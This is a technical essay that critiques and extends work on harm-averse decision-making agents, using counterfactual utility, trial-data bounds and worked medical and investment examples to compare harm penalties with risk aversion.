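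An agent that maximises the harm-penalised utility also faces this dilemma unless it knows which population it is in. If it has a correct model of population A and is moved to population B, it gives treatment 1 and harms ten patients in every hundred. Retraining on survival data won't correct it, because its model of A predicts the survival rates in B perfectly. Theorem 2 guarantees safety after any shift because it assumes the agent has the right model each time, while Theorem 4 assumes its agents have only the interventional distributions. Comparing the theorems therefore shows that knowledge of the coupling is valuable and that an interventional objective can't use it, but not that a counterfactual objective would do better on the same data.

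### A default with a fixed value

There is another exception, in which the agent does more than refuse. Suppose an agent can bet someone's $100 on either of two horses, and the default is not to bet. Without a bet the person has $100 whatever the result of the race, so the harm of a bet is the average amount by which it leaves them below $100. Anyone who knows how often each bet wins can compute this, because every result is compared with the same $100.

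If v is the fixed utility of the default, the designers can set

J(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · max{0, v − U(a, x, y)}

This is an ordinary factual objective with the same expected value as the harm-penalised utility in every environment. Theorem 2 implies that it is never strictly harmful, but the agent still bets when the odds are good enough.

The example satisfies outcome dependence as the paper defines it, because either bet can leave the person with more or less than $100. The proof treats a default with constant utility as ruled out by the assumptions, but the definition allows one because it only compares different actions with each other. Also requiring each action's utility to vary with its own outcome would fill this gap. Most medical decisions meet this requirement, since untreated patients can do well or badly. The requirement matters more when the default is a safe option with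 a known value.

### Exact ties and near-ties

An agent that maximises expected utility is strictly harmful only when its chosen action ties exactly with another in expected utility. If it chooses a, no alternative has higher expected utility, so an alternative with at least as much must have exactly as much. One extra survivor in a million patients would break the tie between treatments 1 and 2, and the agent's choice would no longer count as strictly harmful. Real survival rates will almost never tie exactly, so the case in Theorem 3 will almost never arise.

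Other objectives can lead the agent to choose a harmful treatment even when the two survival rates differ. For example, J could equal the survival rate, minus 0.1 if the agent gives treatment 2. If survival on treatment 1 falls to 75%, treatment 1 still scores 0.75, against 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for treatment 2. If treatment 1 also harms some patients and treatment 2 harms nobody, the agent chooses the treatment with both lower survival and more harm. In this case, though, a trial would reveal the drop in survival.

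The utility maximiser has a more serious problem near a tie, as with the improved version of treatment 2. In a closer case, 80.1% of patients survive on treatment 2, which harms 10%, and 80% survive on treatment 1, which harms nobody. In every 1,000 patients, treatment 2 produces one more survivor than treatment 1 but kills 100 people who would have lived untreated. The utility maximiser gives treatment 2, which isn't strictly harmful here, while an agent with λ above 0.01 rejects it, because 0.801 − 0.1λ is below 0.8.

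With a larger λ, the two agents can disagree over a wide range of survival rates. Suppose treatment 2 has a survival rate s of at least 80%. It harms at most a share 1 − s of the patients, which happens when everyone it kills would have lived untreated. In that case, its score at λ = 1 is s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, which is below the 0.8 of a harmless treatment 1 until s reaches 90%. So for any survival rate on treatment 2 between 80% and 90%, there are populations in which the utility maximiser gives treatment 2 and an agent with λ = 1 gives treatment 1.

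This makes the conflict much less of a coincidence, but it changes what a critic of the utility maximiser has to defend. Avoiding harm causes no extra deaths at an exact tie, but near a tie it causes one in every thousand patients in the first example and up to a hundred in every thousand at λ = 1. Someone who thinks λ should be zero can accept everything the paper proves about ties and still give treatment 2 here.

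### Which comparisons a trial can settle

A later result avoids both the ties and the problem of the default by asking what can be computed from trial data. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, consider losses that may depend on all of a person's potential outcomes. They call a loss additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and only one potential outcome, plus a term that may depend on all the potential outcomes but not on the decision. They prove that data from a randomised trial, or from a study with no hidden common causes, determine the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive.

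The harm-penalised utility fails this condition. For patients who care only about survival, and with no treatment as the default, the value of giving treatment a is

Y_a − λ · Y_0 · (1 − Y_a) = Y_a − λ · Y_0 + λ · Y_0 · Y_a

The last term multiplies two potential outcomes. Its average depends on how many patients would live either way, which the trial data can't determine. The term is absent when the agent gives no treatment, so it also isn't the same for every decision. In population A, treatment 1 scores 0.1λ higher than treatment 2, and in population B it scores 0.1λ lower, so no calculation from the trial data can give the right difference in both. Koch and Imai show more generally that a loss is not additive if it counts killing a patient as worse than failing to save one.

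Some penalties that depend on what would have happened otherwise can still be estimated from data. In one of their examples, a judge can release an arrested person, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial. A penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released depends only on what that person would have done after release. Its average can therefore be estimated from data on people whom judges did release, if the release decisions were as good as random given the recorded information. A penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented can't be estimated this way, because it depends on the same person's behaviour under two different decisions.

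The judge's penalty for needless detention is therefore an interventional objective, even though it concerns something that didn't happen. Koch and Imai show that, when there are more than two options, additive losses like this can lead to decisions that no ordinary loss, based only on the chosen action and its outcome, would reproduce. Koch and colleagues characterise such preferences as those that depend on every potential outcome but not on how the outcomes are combined in one person.

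Knowledge from outside the trial can also make the missing term computable. Koch and Imai show that every counterfactual loss becomes additive if outcomes are binary and treatment can change them in only one direction. A doctor who knows that a drug can't kill anyone who would have lived untreated can put a zero in the top right cell of the table and calculate the other three cells from the survival rates.

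## An investment and a drug dose: harm aversion compared with risk aversion

Richens and colleagues rely on a different piece of outside knowledge in their two numerical examples, about an investment and the dose of an antipsychotic drug. They assume that a person would have had the same luck under either action. They can then calculate harm from averages and standard deviations with a short formula.

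Richens, Beard and Thompson use the formula to compare an agent that avoids harm with one that avoids risk, meaning that it prefers outcomes that vary less. Risk aversion is the obvious interventional substitute for harm aversion, because a trial can measure how much outcomes vary.

### The formula and the assumption of equal luck

The formula is Theorem 5 in the paper. It covers models of the form

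y = μ(a, x) + e · σ(a, x)

where the noise e has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The action and the context set the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the outcome, and e says how lucky the person is. The utility is y itself.

Let ΔU be the mean under action a minus the mean under the default, and let Δσ be the same difference in standard deviations. A person with noise e is better off under a by ΔU + e · Δσ. If this number is negative, the action harms them by that amount. Averaging the harm over all values of e gives

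E[h | a, x] = |Δσ| · φ(z) − ΔU · Φ(−z), with z = ΔU / |Δσ|

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z, which is also the share of people the action harms. The formula in the paper is equivalent but uses the error function. If Δσ is zero, the action changes everyone's outcome by exactly ΔU, so it harms either everyone or nobody.

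A trial can estimate all the numbers in this formula, but it can't show that e would have been the same under both actions. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace that assumption with an adjustable one. They let the two potential outcomes have any correlation ρ, and the difference between them then has the standard deviation

s = √(σ_a² + σ_ā² − 2ρ · σ_a · σ_ā)

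Replacing |Δσ| with s gives the harm for that ρ. Theorem 5 is the case ρ = 1, where s is as small as possible. Harm grows with s, so Theorem 5 gives the lowest harm consistent with the two outcome distributions. Li and colleagues say that no data can identify ρ, and recommend trying a range of values to see whether the conclusions change.

An agent that always sets ρ to 1 uses an interventional objective, because it scores actions only by their means and standard deviations. It can go wrong after an outcome shift for the same reason as an agent that penalises variance. The formula gives the agent an advantage only where the assumption of equal luck is true.

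### Managing Alice's investment

In the first example, Alice has put $80 into the stock market. She expects to get back an amount Y, which has a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Y can be negative, so she can lose more than she put in. Her new AI assistant can do one of three things:

- It can multiply her investment by some number K between 0 and 20, so that she gets K · Y.
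- It can make a clever trade that adds $10 to her return for certain.
- It can cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

The default is to leave the investment alone (K = 1). Assuming equal luck is safe here because the market does the same thing whatever the assistant chooses.

The table gives the results in dollars. The fourth column is the standard deviation of the change the assistant makes to Alice's return, compared with leaving the investment alone.

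| Option | Average return | SD of return | SD of change | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 158 | 2,058 |
| Multiply by 1.6 | 160 | 160 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Add $10 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cancel | 80 | 0 | 100 | 51 | 31 |

An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies Alice's investment by 20. She then has a 16% chance of a negative return, and in those cases she loses about $1,050 on average. If the assistant had left her investment alone, she would have lost about $53 in the same cases.

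The second agent maximises the average return minus β times its variance. Multiplying by K scores 100K − 10,000βK², the sure gain scores 110 − 10,000β, and cancelling scores 80. The best multiplier is K = 1/(200β), capped at 20. When K is below the cap, this choice scores 1/(4β).

The sure gain scores higher than cancelling only if β is below 0.003, and for every such β, multiplying scores higher still. Multiplying scores highest until β reaches 0.003125, where the best K has fallen to 1.6. After that, the agent cancels. So it never takes the sure gain. It also never reduces Alice's investment without cancelling it, although Richens and colleagues write that it will.

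The third and fourth columns of the table show why. The trade adds a sure $10 but leaves all of the market's risk in Alice's return, so it incurs the variance penalty even though the assistant didn't create that risk. Cancelling removes the risk, so it incurs no penalty. Harm depends instead on how the assistant changes Alice's return. The trade always adds $10, but the effect of cancelling varies as much as the market does, because Alice misses out on whatever she would have made.

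The agent never takes the sure gain of $10, but it would take any sure gain above $11.25 for some values of β. For example, it would take $12 if β were between about 0.0031 and 0.0032. The agent always prefers the sure gain to leaving the investment alone, because the two have the same variance. It passes up the $10 only because the example doesn't let it combine the trade with another option.

### How much risk the harm-averse agent takes

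The third agent maximises the average return minus λ times the expected harm. For K of at least 1, the formula gives a harm of $8.33 for each unit by which K exceeds 1, so the score is

100K − 8.33λ(K − 1)

This is a straight line in K, so the best choice is always at one end, K = 20 or K = 1. Multiplying by 20 scores 2,000 − 158.3λ, which is more than the sure gain's 110 until λ reaches about 11.9. Above that, the agent takes the sure gain.

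An agent with λ = 10 gives harm eleven times the weight of an equal benefit. It still multiplies Alice's investment by 20, because the expected benefit is 13 times the expected harm and the agent has no other reason to avoid a gamble. Most people would want an assistant handling Alice's $80 to be far more careful. Harm aversion makes the agent careful only if λ is very large or the utility function penalizes risk.

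Richens and colleagues make two sign errors in this example. For K below 1, they give the harm as 59.9(1 − K), but the formula gives 108.3(1 − K), so halving the investment harms Alice by $54, not $30. Their expression for the harm of cancelling the investment gives $30.7, but the harm is $50.7. The $30.7 is the expected benefit of cancelling, from the cases where the market would have returned less than $80. Neither error affects the agent's choice, because the sure gain harms nobody and, even with no penalty for harm, has a higher average return than reducing or cancelling the investment.

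### Whether the cautious agent is making a mistake

If Alice's utility is her return, cancelling is strictly harmful, because the sure gain has a higher average return and causes no harm. But suppose Alice dislikes risk, as many people do, and values an amount of money m at −exp(−2βm), a standard utility function for risk aversion. When returns are normally distributed, maximising her expected utility is the same as maximising the mean minus β times the variance, so the second agent does exactly what she would want. If her β is above 0.003125, she prefers getting her $80 back to any other option.

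The example is therefore weak evidence that penalising variance is a mistake. It better supports the paper's narrower claim that Alice may care about the cause of a loss as well as its size. She may mind a loss more if her assistant caused it than if the market did, and no penalty on the variance of her return can represent that preference.

Regret theory, an older theory of choice from economics, has a similar structure. In this theory, people feel regret if the option they turned down would have paid more, and they rejoice if it would have paid less. Koch and colleagues show that their theory of counterfactual utility includes regret theory as a special case. David Bell's 1982 version of regret theory gives a loss relative to the other option more weight than an equal gain. Harm-penalised utility does this too, but it always compares outcomes with the default rather than with the option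 the person turned down.

Regret can also explain choices that ordinary risk aversion can't. In experiments that Koch and colleagues cite, most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so no utility function of money alone, however risk-averse, can fit both choices. Bell's version of regret fits them for some parameter values if the two lotteries are independent. That describes how people choose, not whether an AI agent should choose the same way.

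### The dose of aripiprazole

The second example uses data from real trials. Aripiprazole is an antipsychotic, and the outcome y is the improvement in a patient's symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which adds up 30 items rated from 1 to 7. The model for a dose of a milligrams a day is

y = θ_1 · a + θ_2 · f(a) + ε

f(a) = [a³ − 1.5 · max(0, a − 10)³ + 0.5 · max(0, a − 30)³] / 900

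Richens and colleagues treat θ_1 and θ_2 as independent normal variables, with means of 0.937 and −1.156 and variances of 0.03 and 0.10, respectively. The θ_1 term adds nearly a point of improvement per milligram, and the θ_2 term bends the curve downwards as the dose rises. The average effect peaks at 10.4 points, at a dose of 19.3 mg.

The default is a dose of zero. The noise ε is the same with and without the drug, so it cancels when we compare the two outcomes. The remaining spread comes from θ_1 and θ_2 and grows with the dose, so higher doses carry more expected harm.

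With λ = 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 mg to 17.3 mg. The paper also reports that a dose below 19.3 mg can cut harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%. Recalculating from the published parameters shows that these figures apply to a dose of about 16.3 mg, so they don't describe the agent with λ = 100.

| Dose | Average effect (points) | Expected harm (points) | Loss of effect | Cut in harm |
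|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.0053 | – | – |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 0.0012 | 0.9% | 78% |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 0.0005 | 2% | 90% |

The harm is small in absolute terms, which the percentages don't show. At the best dose it is about 0.005 points, on a scale where a change in a single item is a whole point, and the benefit is about 2,000 times as large. λ therefore has to be large to change the dose noticeably. With λ = 1 the penalty is 0.005 points, and even λ = 10 lowers the best dose by little more than half a milligram.

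Richens and colleagues defend the large λ by saying that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. But the ratio is already about 2,000 to 1 when λ is zero. Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg to 17.3 mg gives up about 22 points of average effect for each point of harm avoided, which is hard to justify on the paper's numbers.

Side effects give doctors a reason to consider lower doses, but the utility function in this example counts only symptoms. *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), the source of the model, estimates that 10.4 mg a day gives 80% of the maximum effect and suggests that this could help to avoid side effects. An agent could account for side effects with an ordinary utility function, since a trial can measure how often each dose causes them.

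### What the variances in the model describe

The result can be read as harm to patients only if θ_1 and θ_2 vary from one patient to another, and in the source they don't. Crippa and Orsini pooled the results of five trials to estimate one average curve. The variances 0.03 and 0.10 measure how uncertain that average is, and Crippa and Orsini use them to draw the confidence interval around the curve. Their model has a separate term for differences between trials, and a statistical test found no substantial differences.

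At 19.3 mg, the formula therefore gives a 0.4% chance that the trial results are misleading and the drug does more harm than good on average. It does not mean that 0.4% of patients would do worse than with no treatment.

Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, describe the formula for the expected loss from this possibility. Statisticians have used it since the middle of the last century to value information. In the dose example, the expected loss of 0.005 points is also the amount patients would gain on average if their doctors could learn the drug's true average effect before choosing between 19.3 mg and nothing.

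Even this figure is too high. Crippa and Orsini report a covariance of −0.05 between the two estimates, so if θ_1 is higher than estimated, θ_2 is probably lower, and the two errors partly cancel. Richens and colleagues set the covariance to zero "for simplicity". Including it reduces the standard deviation of the average effect at 19.3 mg from about 4.0 points to 1.7, and the computed harm falls below a billionth of a point. An agent with λ = 100 would then have practically no reason to lower the dose.

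### How much harm the drug might do to patients

Patients' improvement varied widely in the five trials. Its standard deviation was between 18 and 29 points, and within each trial it was similar at every dose, including zero. In the paper's model, this variation is part of ε, which cancels. This assumes that a patient who improves by 20 points more than average on the drug would also have improved by 20 points more than average on the placebo.

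The method of Li and colleagues shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose improvement has a standard deviation of 23 points on both the drug and the placebo, and the drug adds 10.4 points on average. The harm then depends on the correlation between a patient's two potential outcomes.

| Correlation ρ | Share of patients harmed | Expected harm (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 0.8 |
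| 0.5 | 33% | 4.9 |
| 0 | 37% | 8.4 |
| −1 | 41% | 13.6 |

A trial would give the same results in every row. The top and bottom rows are both implausible. In the top row, the drug helps every patient by exactly the same amount, and in the bottom row, the patients who do best on the placebo do worst on the drug.

In *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022) use 66 trials with 17,202 patients to study how much the effects of antipsychotics in general vary between patients. The unknown quantity in their analysis is the correlation between how much a patient improves on a placebo and how much the drug adds. If this correlation is negative, the drug tends to add most for the patients who improve least on a placebo, so its effect can differ greatly between patients even though improvement varies no more on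 the drug than on the placebo.

They estimate the correlation in three ways and get values between −0.32 and −0.62. Using −0.32, the most cautious value, they find that the drugs' effect has a mean of 8.6 points and a standard deviation of 13.5. A quarter of patients do at least half a point worse on the drug than they would have done on a placebo. With the mean as ΔU and the standard deviation as |Δσ|, Theorem 5's formula gives an expected harm of about 2.1 points, some 400 times the paper's figure for aripiprazole. With the strongest correlation, −0.62, the standard deviation is 23.3 points and the expected harm is about 5.6.

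These estimates rest on assumptions too. The value of −0.62 comes from one trial in which patients on the placebo later switched to an antipsychotic, and their further improvement is counted as the effect of the drug. The symptom score at the time of the switch is used to calculate both the placebo effect and the drug effect. If that score is too high by chance, the placebo looks worse and the drug looks better, so random error alone would produce a negative correlation.

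An earlier analysis of the same 17,202 patients led to the opposite conclusion. It found that responses varied less on antipsychotics than on placebo, according to *Understanding variability*, a review of such methods. The researchers took this as a sign that the drugs help everyone by a similar amount. McCutcheon and colleagues reversed the conclusion by changing the assumed correlation. Estimates of this kind are probably the best available, and they make the top row of the table hard to believe, but they don't identify the harm the way a trial identifies an average effect.

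We can't tell from this which dose does the least harm. If the drug's effect varied by the same amount at every dose, harm would be lowest where the average effect is highest, and a harm-averse agent would stay at 19.3 mg. It would choose a lower dose only if the effect varied more at higher doses, by enough to outweigh the gain in the average effect. Similar standard deviations across doses don't show whether it does.

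### A population where penalising variance backfires

In the paper's dose model, penalising variance is a good substitute for penalising harm. Untreated patients' outcomes differ only by ε, so apart from that term, outcomes at a given dose vary only because the dose affects patients differently. An agent that subtracts β times the variance chooses 17.3 mg when β is about 0.05, the same dose as the harm-averse agent with λ = 100.

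Richens and colleagues then describe an outcome shift that distinguishes harm aversion from risk aversion. They add a noise term η · (10 − 0.5a) to the outcome, where η is a standard normal variable. The added noise has a standard deviation of 10 points in untreated patients and falls to zero at 20 mg. The average effect of each dose stays the same, so 19.3 mg is still the best dose for an agent that maximises expected utility.

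The variance is now lowest at about 16.7 mg. For any positive β, the agent that penalises variance picks a dose between 16.7 mg and 19.3 mg. With β = 0.05, it picks about 18.1 mg. According to the paper, every such dose has a lower average effect and causes more harm than 19.3 mg, which would make the variance penalty strictly harmful.

The claim is correct if we merge the noise terms into a single draw, as Theorem 5 requires. But in the paper's equation, η is drawn independently of the other noise, and then the lower dose does less harm.

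| | 18.1 mg | 19.3 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect (points) | 10.37 | 10.40 |
| Expected harm, one draw | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Expected harm, separate draws | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The two versions have the same distribution of outcomes at every dose, including zero, so no trial could distinguish them. The agent that penalises variance gives 18.1 mg in both, which is strictly harmful in the first version but not in the second. A harm-averse agent would give more than 19.3 mg in the first version and less in the second, but only if it knew which version was true.

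## A hospital that has only trial data: penalising the worst-case harm

The harm-averse agents in the 2022 paper always know which version is true, because Theorem 2 assumes that they have the correct causal model of every new population. A hospital that starts admitting different patients can run a new trial, but will learn only the outcome distributions from it.

Richens and colleagues discuss in an appendix where a causal model might come from. In a computer simulation, anyone can rerun the same noise with a different action and see what would have happened. For real patients, they point to deep-learning systems that generate counterfactuals, such as the brain scan a person with multiple sclerosis would have had without the disease. They add that people also reason about counterfactuals without perfect models. The deep-learning systems may be useful, but survival data can't show that their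 counterfactuals are right. A network trained on trial results fits populations A and B equally well, so if it predicts less harm from treatment 1, that prediction comes from assumptions in its design.

The same appendix makes a more modest proposal, which needs no causal model. The agent can penalise the largest harm consistent with the trial results.

### How much harm the survival rates allow

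Patients whom a treatment harms would survive under the default and die on the treatment. Their share of the population therefore can't be larger than the share who would survive under the default, or than the share who die on the treatment. If those two shares add up to more than 1, they must also overlap. This gives

max{0, P(Y_ā = 1) + P(Y_a = 0) − 1} ≤ E[h | a] ≤ min{P(Y_ā = 1), P(Y_a = 0)}

for patients who care only about survival. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the same bounds for the probability that a treatment saves someone, with the two actions swapped. They also show that the bounds are sharp, so no one can improve them without more data or more assumptions.

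The lower bound on harm is above zero only if the treatment lowers survival. If 90% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on a drug, the drug must harm at least 10% of patients. If a treatment raises survival, we can never prove from overall survival rates that it harms anyone. For treatments 1 and 2, the harm can be anything from 0 to 0.2.

Recording more about the patients narrows the range, as Nathan Kallus shows in *What's the Harm?* (2022). Suppose half of the patients have a mild form of the disease, which 90% survive untreated and 100% survive with treatment. The other half have a severe form, which 10% survive untreated and 60% survive with treatment. Overall survival is still 50% without treatment and 80% with it. But the treatment can't harm any patients with the mild form, because none of them die on it, and it can harm at most 10% of those with the severe form, because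 the rest would die untreated. The upper bound on harm for the whole population falls from 20% to 5%.

### An agent that penalises the upper bound

Write H(a) for the upper bound on the harm of action a. The worst-case agent maximises

P(Y_a = 1) − λ · H(a)

The designers have to set H to zero for the default action, no treatment, because it can't harm anyone relative to itself. If they use the formula for the upper bound instead, they get min{0.5, 0.5} = 0.5, and the agent then prefers either treatment to no treatment however large λ is.

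The appendix also has an error in its formula for the harm when a patient has died on the treatment. It divides P(Y_a = 0) by P(Y_ā = 1), but the ratio should be inverted. For treatment 2, the printed formula gives 0.4 per death, or 0.08 per patient, which is less than the true harm of 0.1 in population A. The bound on the joint probability just before the formula is correct.

Treatments 1 and 2 both score 0.8 − 0.2λ, and withholding treatment scores 0.5. If λ is below 1.5, the agent gives one of the treatments but has no reason to choose the harmless one, treatment 1. If λ is above 1.5, it gives neither, and 30 more patients in every hundred die than if it gave treatment 1. A harm-averse agent with the correct model would give treatment 1 at any positive λ.

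The worst-case agent has an interventional objective, so it can't respond to the difference between populations A and B.

The penalty also never changes which treatment the agent prefers, only whether it treats the patient at all. A higher survival rate raises the first term of the score and can't raise H, since there are fewer deaths that the treatment could have caused. The agent therefore prefers the treatment with the highest survival rate, as a utility maximiser does. At every λ, it prefers the improved version of treatment 2, which cures 81% and kills 19%, to the harmless treatment 1.

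Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, prove a more general result. They look for the change to an existing policy that saves the most patients while keeping the worst-case harm below a limit. When the only outcomes are survival and death, there is always a best change that either leaves each patient on their current treatment or moves them to the one with the highest survival rate for patients like them.

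The limit does affect who should switch first. In one of their examples, a switch raises the rate of good outcomes from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, but the switch could leave up to 15% of its members worse off, compared with at most 5% of the second group. Dividing each group's gain by its maximum possible harm gives 3.3 for the first and 8 for the second, so the second group has priority despite its smaller gain.

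### A guarantee that needs no causal model

The worst-case agent can still promise something about harm. Suppose it gives treatment a when it could have chosen the default. Then a must score at least as high as the default:

P(Y_a = 1) − λ · H(a) ≥ P(Y_ā = 1)

The gain in survival is therefore at least λ · H(a), which is at least λ times the true expected harm. By Theorem 1 in the paper, the gain also equals expected benefit minus expected harm. It follows that

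E[b | a] ≥ (1 + λ) · E[h | a]

The proof doesn't use the coupling, so the result holds in every population consistent with the trial data. After an outcome shift, the agent can retrain on a new trial to restore the guarantee. Richens and colleagues say that using the upper bound on harm ensures a fixed ratio of benefit to harm, which is correct when both are measured relative to the default.

A fixed function J can do the same. Let J be 1 if the patient survives, 0 if they die under the default, and −λ if they die on any other action. J penalises the whole death rate on the treatment instead of H(a). That rate is never smaller than H(a), so the same proof works, but the agent refuses treatment more often. If 10% of patients survive untreated and 50% survive on a treatment, the worst-case agent gives the treatment when λ is below 4, while the agent that maximises J gives it only when λ is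 below 0.8.

These guarantees narrow the claim that an agent with an interventional objective cannot be harm-averse. Richens and colleagues call agents harm-averse if they risk harm only for a comparatively greater benefit. An agent with only trial data can meet that description relative to the default, without always choosing the default. But it can't reliably avoid harm that an equally good treatment would have spared the patient, which is the failure that Theorem 4 concerns.

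Whether the guarantee makes the agent refuse a helpful treatment depends on how many patients die on it. If 99% of patients survive with the treatment and half survive without it, the gain in survival is 49 times the largest possible harm, so even a very cautious agent treats. If 80% survive with the treatment, the ratio is only 1.5. No other rule based on the trial alone can offer the same guarantee and allow more treatment, because some population consistent with the trial has the worst-case harm. At λ = 2, for example, the agent must refuse treatment 1, because the treatment might save 50% of patients and harm 20%, and λ = 2 requires it to save at least three patients for each one it harms.

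One could object that this objective gives extra weight to the people a treatment might harm, but none to those who die because the agent refused to treat them. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, consider several ways to handle the unknown harm. Each minimises the most a policy could lose compared with some reference policy.

For a single treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%, their approach has these consequences:

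- Compared with never treating, the best rule treats if λ is below 1.5. This is the worst-case agent.
- Compared with always treating, the best rule treats at any λ, because the treatment might harm nobody.
- Compared with an oracle that knows how many patients the treatment harms, the best rule treats if λ is below 3. At that point, treating could lose 0.2λ − 0.3 = 0.3, and refusing could also lose 0.3.

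The last rule seems the most reasonable if refusing treatment can be as serious a mistake as giving it. But it gives up the guarantee, since with λ = 2 it recommends treatment even though the benefit might be only 2.5 times the harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the approach to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, and found that the recommended decisions varied substantially with the reference policy and the weight on harm. A hospital with only trial data therefore has to decide how to handle the unknown coupling as well as choose a value of λ.

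### A limit on harm instead of a price

A hospital may find it easier to set a limit on how many patients it harms than to choose λ. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) shows how to enforce such a limit with data from a randomised trial. Under its rule, the probability that the next patient gets the treatment and is worse off for it stays below α, a level the hospital chooses.

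The method splits the trial data in two. One part serves to estimate survival rates for different kinds of patient and to rank patients by their expected gain per unit of worst-case harm. In the other part, the method counts possible victims. These are treated patients who died, since they might have lived untreated, and untreated patients who survived, since the treatment might have killed them. For each kind of patient, it uses whichever of the two groups should give the lower count. When a new patient arrives, it computes

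p = (1 + possible victims ranked at least as high as the new patient) / (1 + all patients used for the count)

and treats the patient if p is at most α and the estimated gain is positive. Bad estimates can lead to a poor ranking, which costs survivors, but they don't break the limit on harm. The limit holds for trials of any size, whereas the worst-case agent's guarantee assumed that the hospital knew the survival rates exactly. The new patient does have to come from the same population as the trial, so the hospital needs a new trial after an outcome shift.

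Jin and Egami also prove that, if the survival rates are known, the policy that saves the most patients under such a limit treats those whose gain is at least some multiple of their worst-case harm. The limit determines the multiple. The worst-case agent follows the same rule, with λ in place of α.

In the example with mild and severe cases, a limit of 5% lets the hospital treat everybody. A limit of 3% lets it treat all the mild cases but only 60% of the severe ones. Survival then falls from 80% to 70%, so ten more patients in every hundred die to prevent at most two cases of harm. Stating the limit as a small percentage can hide a trade-off that most people would reject.

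### Which penalties a trial can evaluate exactly

All these rules avoid relying on the average harm, which can't be determined from the trial. Koch and Imai prove that trial data are enough to compare policies exactly if and only if the objective is additive, meaning that it has no decision-dependent term that combines potential outcomes. For one treatment and two outcomes, their test uses the value of treating each of the four kinds of patient minus the value of not treating them. The objective is additive if and only if the differences for the two kinds of patient whom the treatment doesn't affect have the same sum as the differences for those it saves and those it harms.

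With the harm-penalised utility, treatment makes no difference to a patient who would live either way or one who would die either way, so their values add up to 0. Saving a patient is worth 1 and harming one is worth −(1 + λ), which add up to −λ. The two sums are equal only if λ is zero.

An additive objective must recommend the same decision for both extreme populations in the example of the pill and the placebo. In one, half live and half die regardless of treatment, and in the other, the treatment saves half and harms half. Anyone who thinks doctors should treat these populations differently has a preference that no trial can evaluate.

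When there are only two actions, additive objectives offer nothing new, because Koch and Imai prove that each one ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary objective. Suppose a doctor wants to subtract r whenever a patient gets a treatment they would have survived without. The value of treating minus the value of not treating is then

Y_1 − Y_0 − r · Y_0 = Y_1 − (1 + r) · Y_0

An ordinary objective that assigns survival without treatment a value of 1 + r gives exactly the same difference. Although the penalty is defined using a counterfactual, the agent behaves as if it valued untreated survival more.

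With three or more actions, this can fail. Koch and Imai give a numerical version of the judge's decision between release, supervision and detention. They assign a loss of 1 to a crime, 0.03 to supervision and 0.3 to detention. Of the arrested people, 60% would commit a crime if released, 55% if supervised and none if detained. The expected loss per person is therefore 0.6 for release, 0.58 for supervision and 0.3 for detention, so the judge detains everyone.

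We now add a penalty of r for each more lenient option under which a detained person would have committed no crime, and a penalty of r/10 for supervising someone who would have committed no crime if released. The loss is then 0.3 + 0.85r for detention and 0.58 + 0.04r for supervision. Supervision becomes the best decision when r reaches about 0.35, and release when r reaches 0.5.

In this example, higher fixed costs of both detention and supervision could also make the judge release people. But no ordinary objective matches the penalised one in every population. With the penalty, the choice between detaining and releasing people depends partly on how they would behave under supervision, while an ordinary objective compares two options only by their own outcomes. Additive objectives can therefore express some concern for people whom a decision burdens needlessly.

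### Knowledge that narrows the range

A hospital often knows something about a drug that isn't in the survival rates. It might assume that patients who would live untreated are no more likely than other patients to die on the treatment. Scauda and colleagues show that the largest possible harm is then P(Y_ā = 1) · P(Y_a = 0), which is the harm when the two outcomes are independent. For treatments 1 and 2 this is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Li and colleagues make a stronger assumption when they train their agents, which is that the copula is known. The copula is a function that combines the separate outcome distributions into a joint one, so knowing it gives the harm a single value.

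Another option is to assume a limit on the harm. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) describes an assumption from earlier work that at most a share ε of the population responds in the wrong direction. With ε = 0, this becomes monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment never harms anyone.

The table shows how these assumptions affect a worst-case agent choosing between a treatment with 80% survival and no treatment, with 50% survival.

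| What the hospital assumes | Largest possible harm | Treats if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the survival rates | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Those who would live untreated are no likelier than others to die on it | 0.1 | 3 |
| It harms at most 2% of patients | 0.02 | 15 |
| It never harms anyone | 0 | no limit |

Under monotonicity the harm penalty passes Koch and Imai's test, but if patients care only about survival, it also makes no difference to which action is best. With several actions, monotonicity means that the actions can be ordered so that each is at least as good for every patient as the one before. The last action has the highest survival rate and harms nobody, so a harm-averse agent and a utility maximiser can both choose it.

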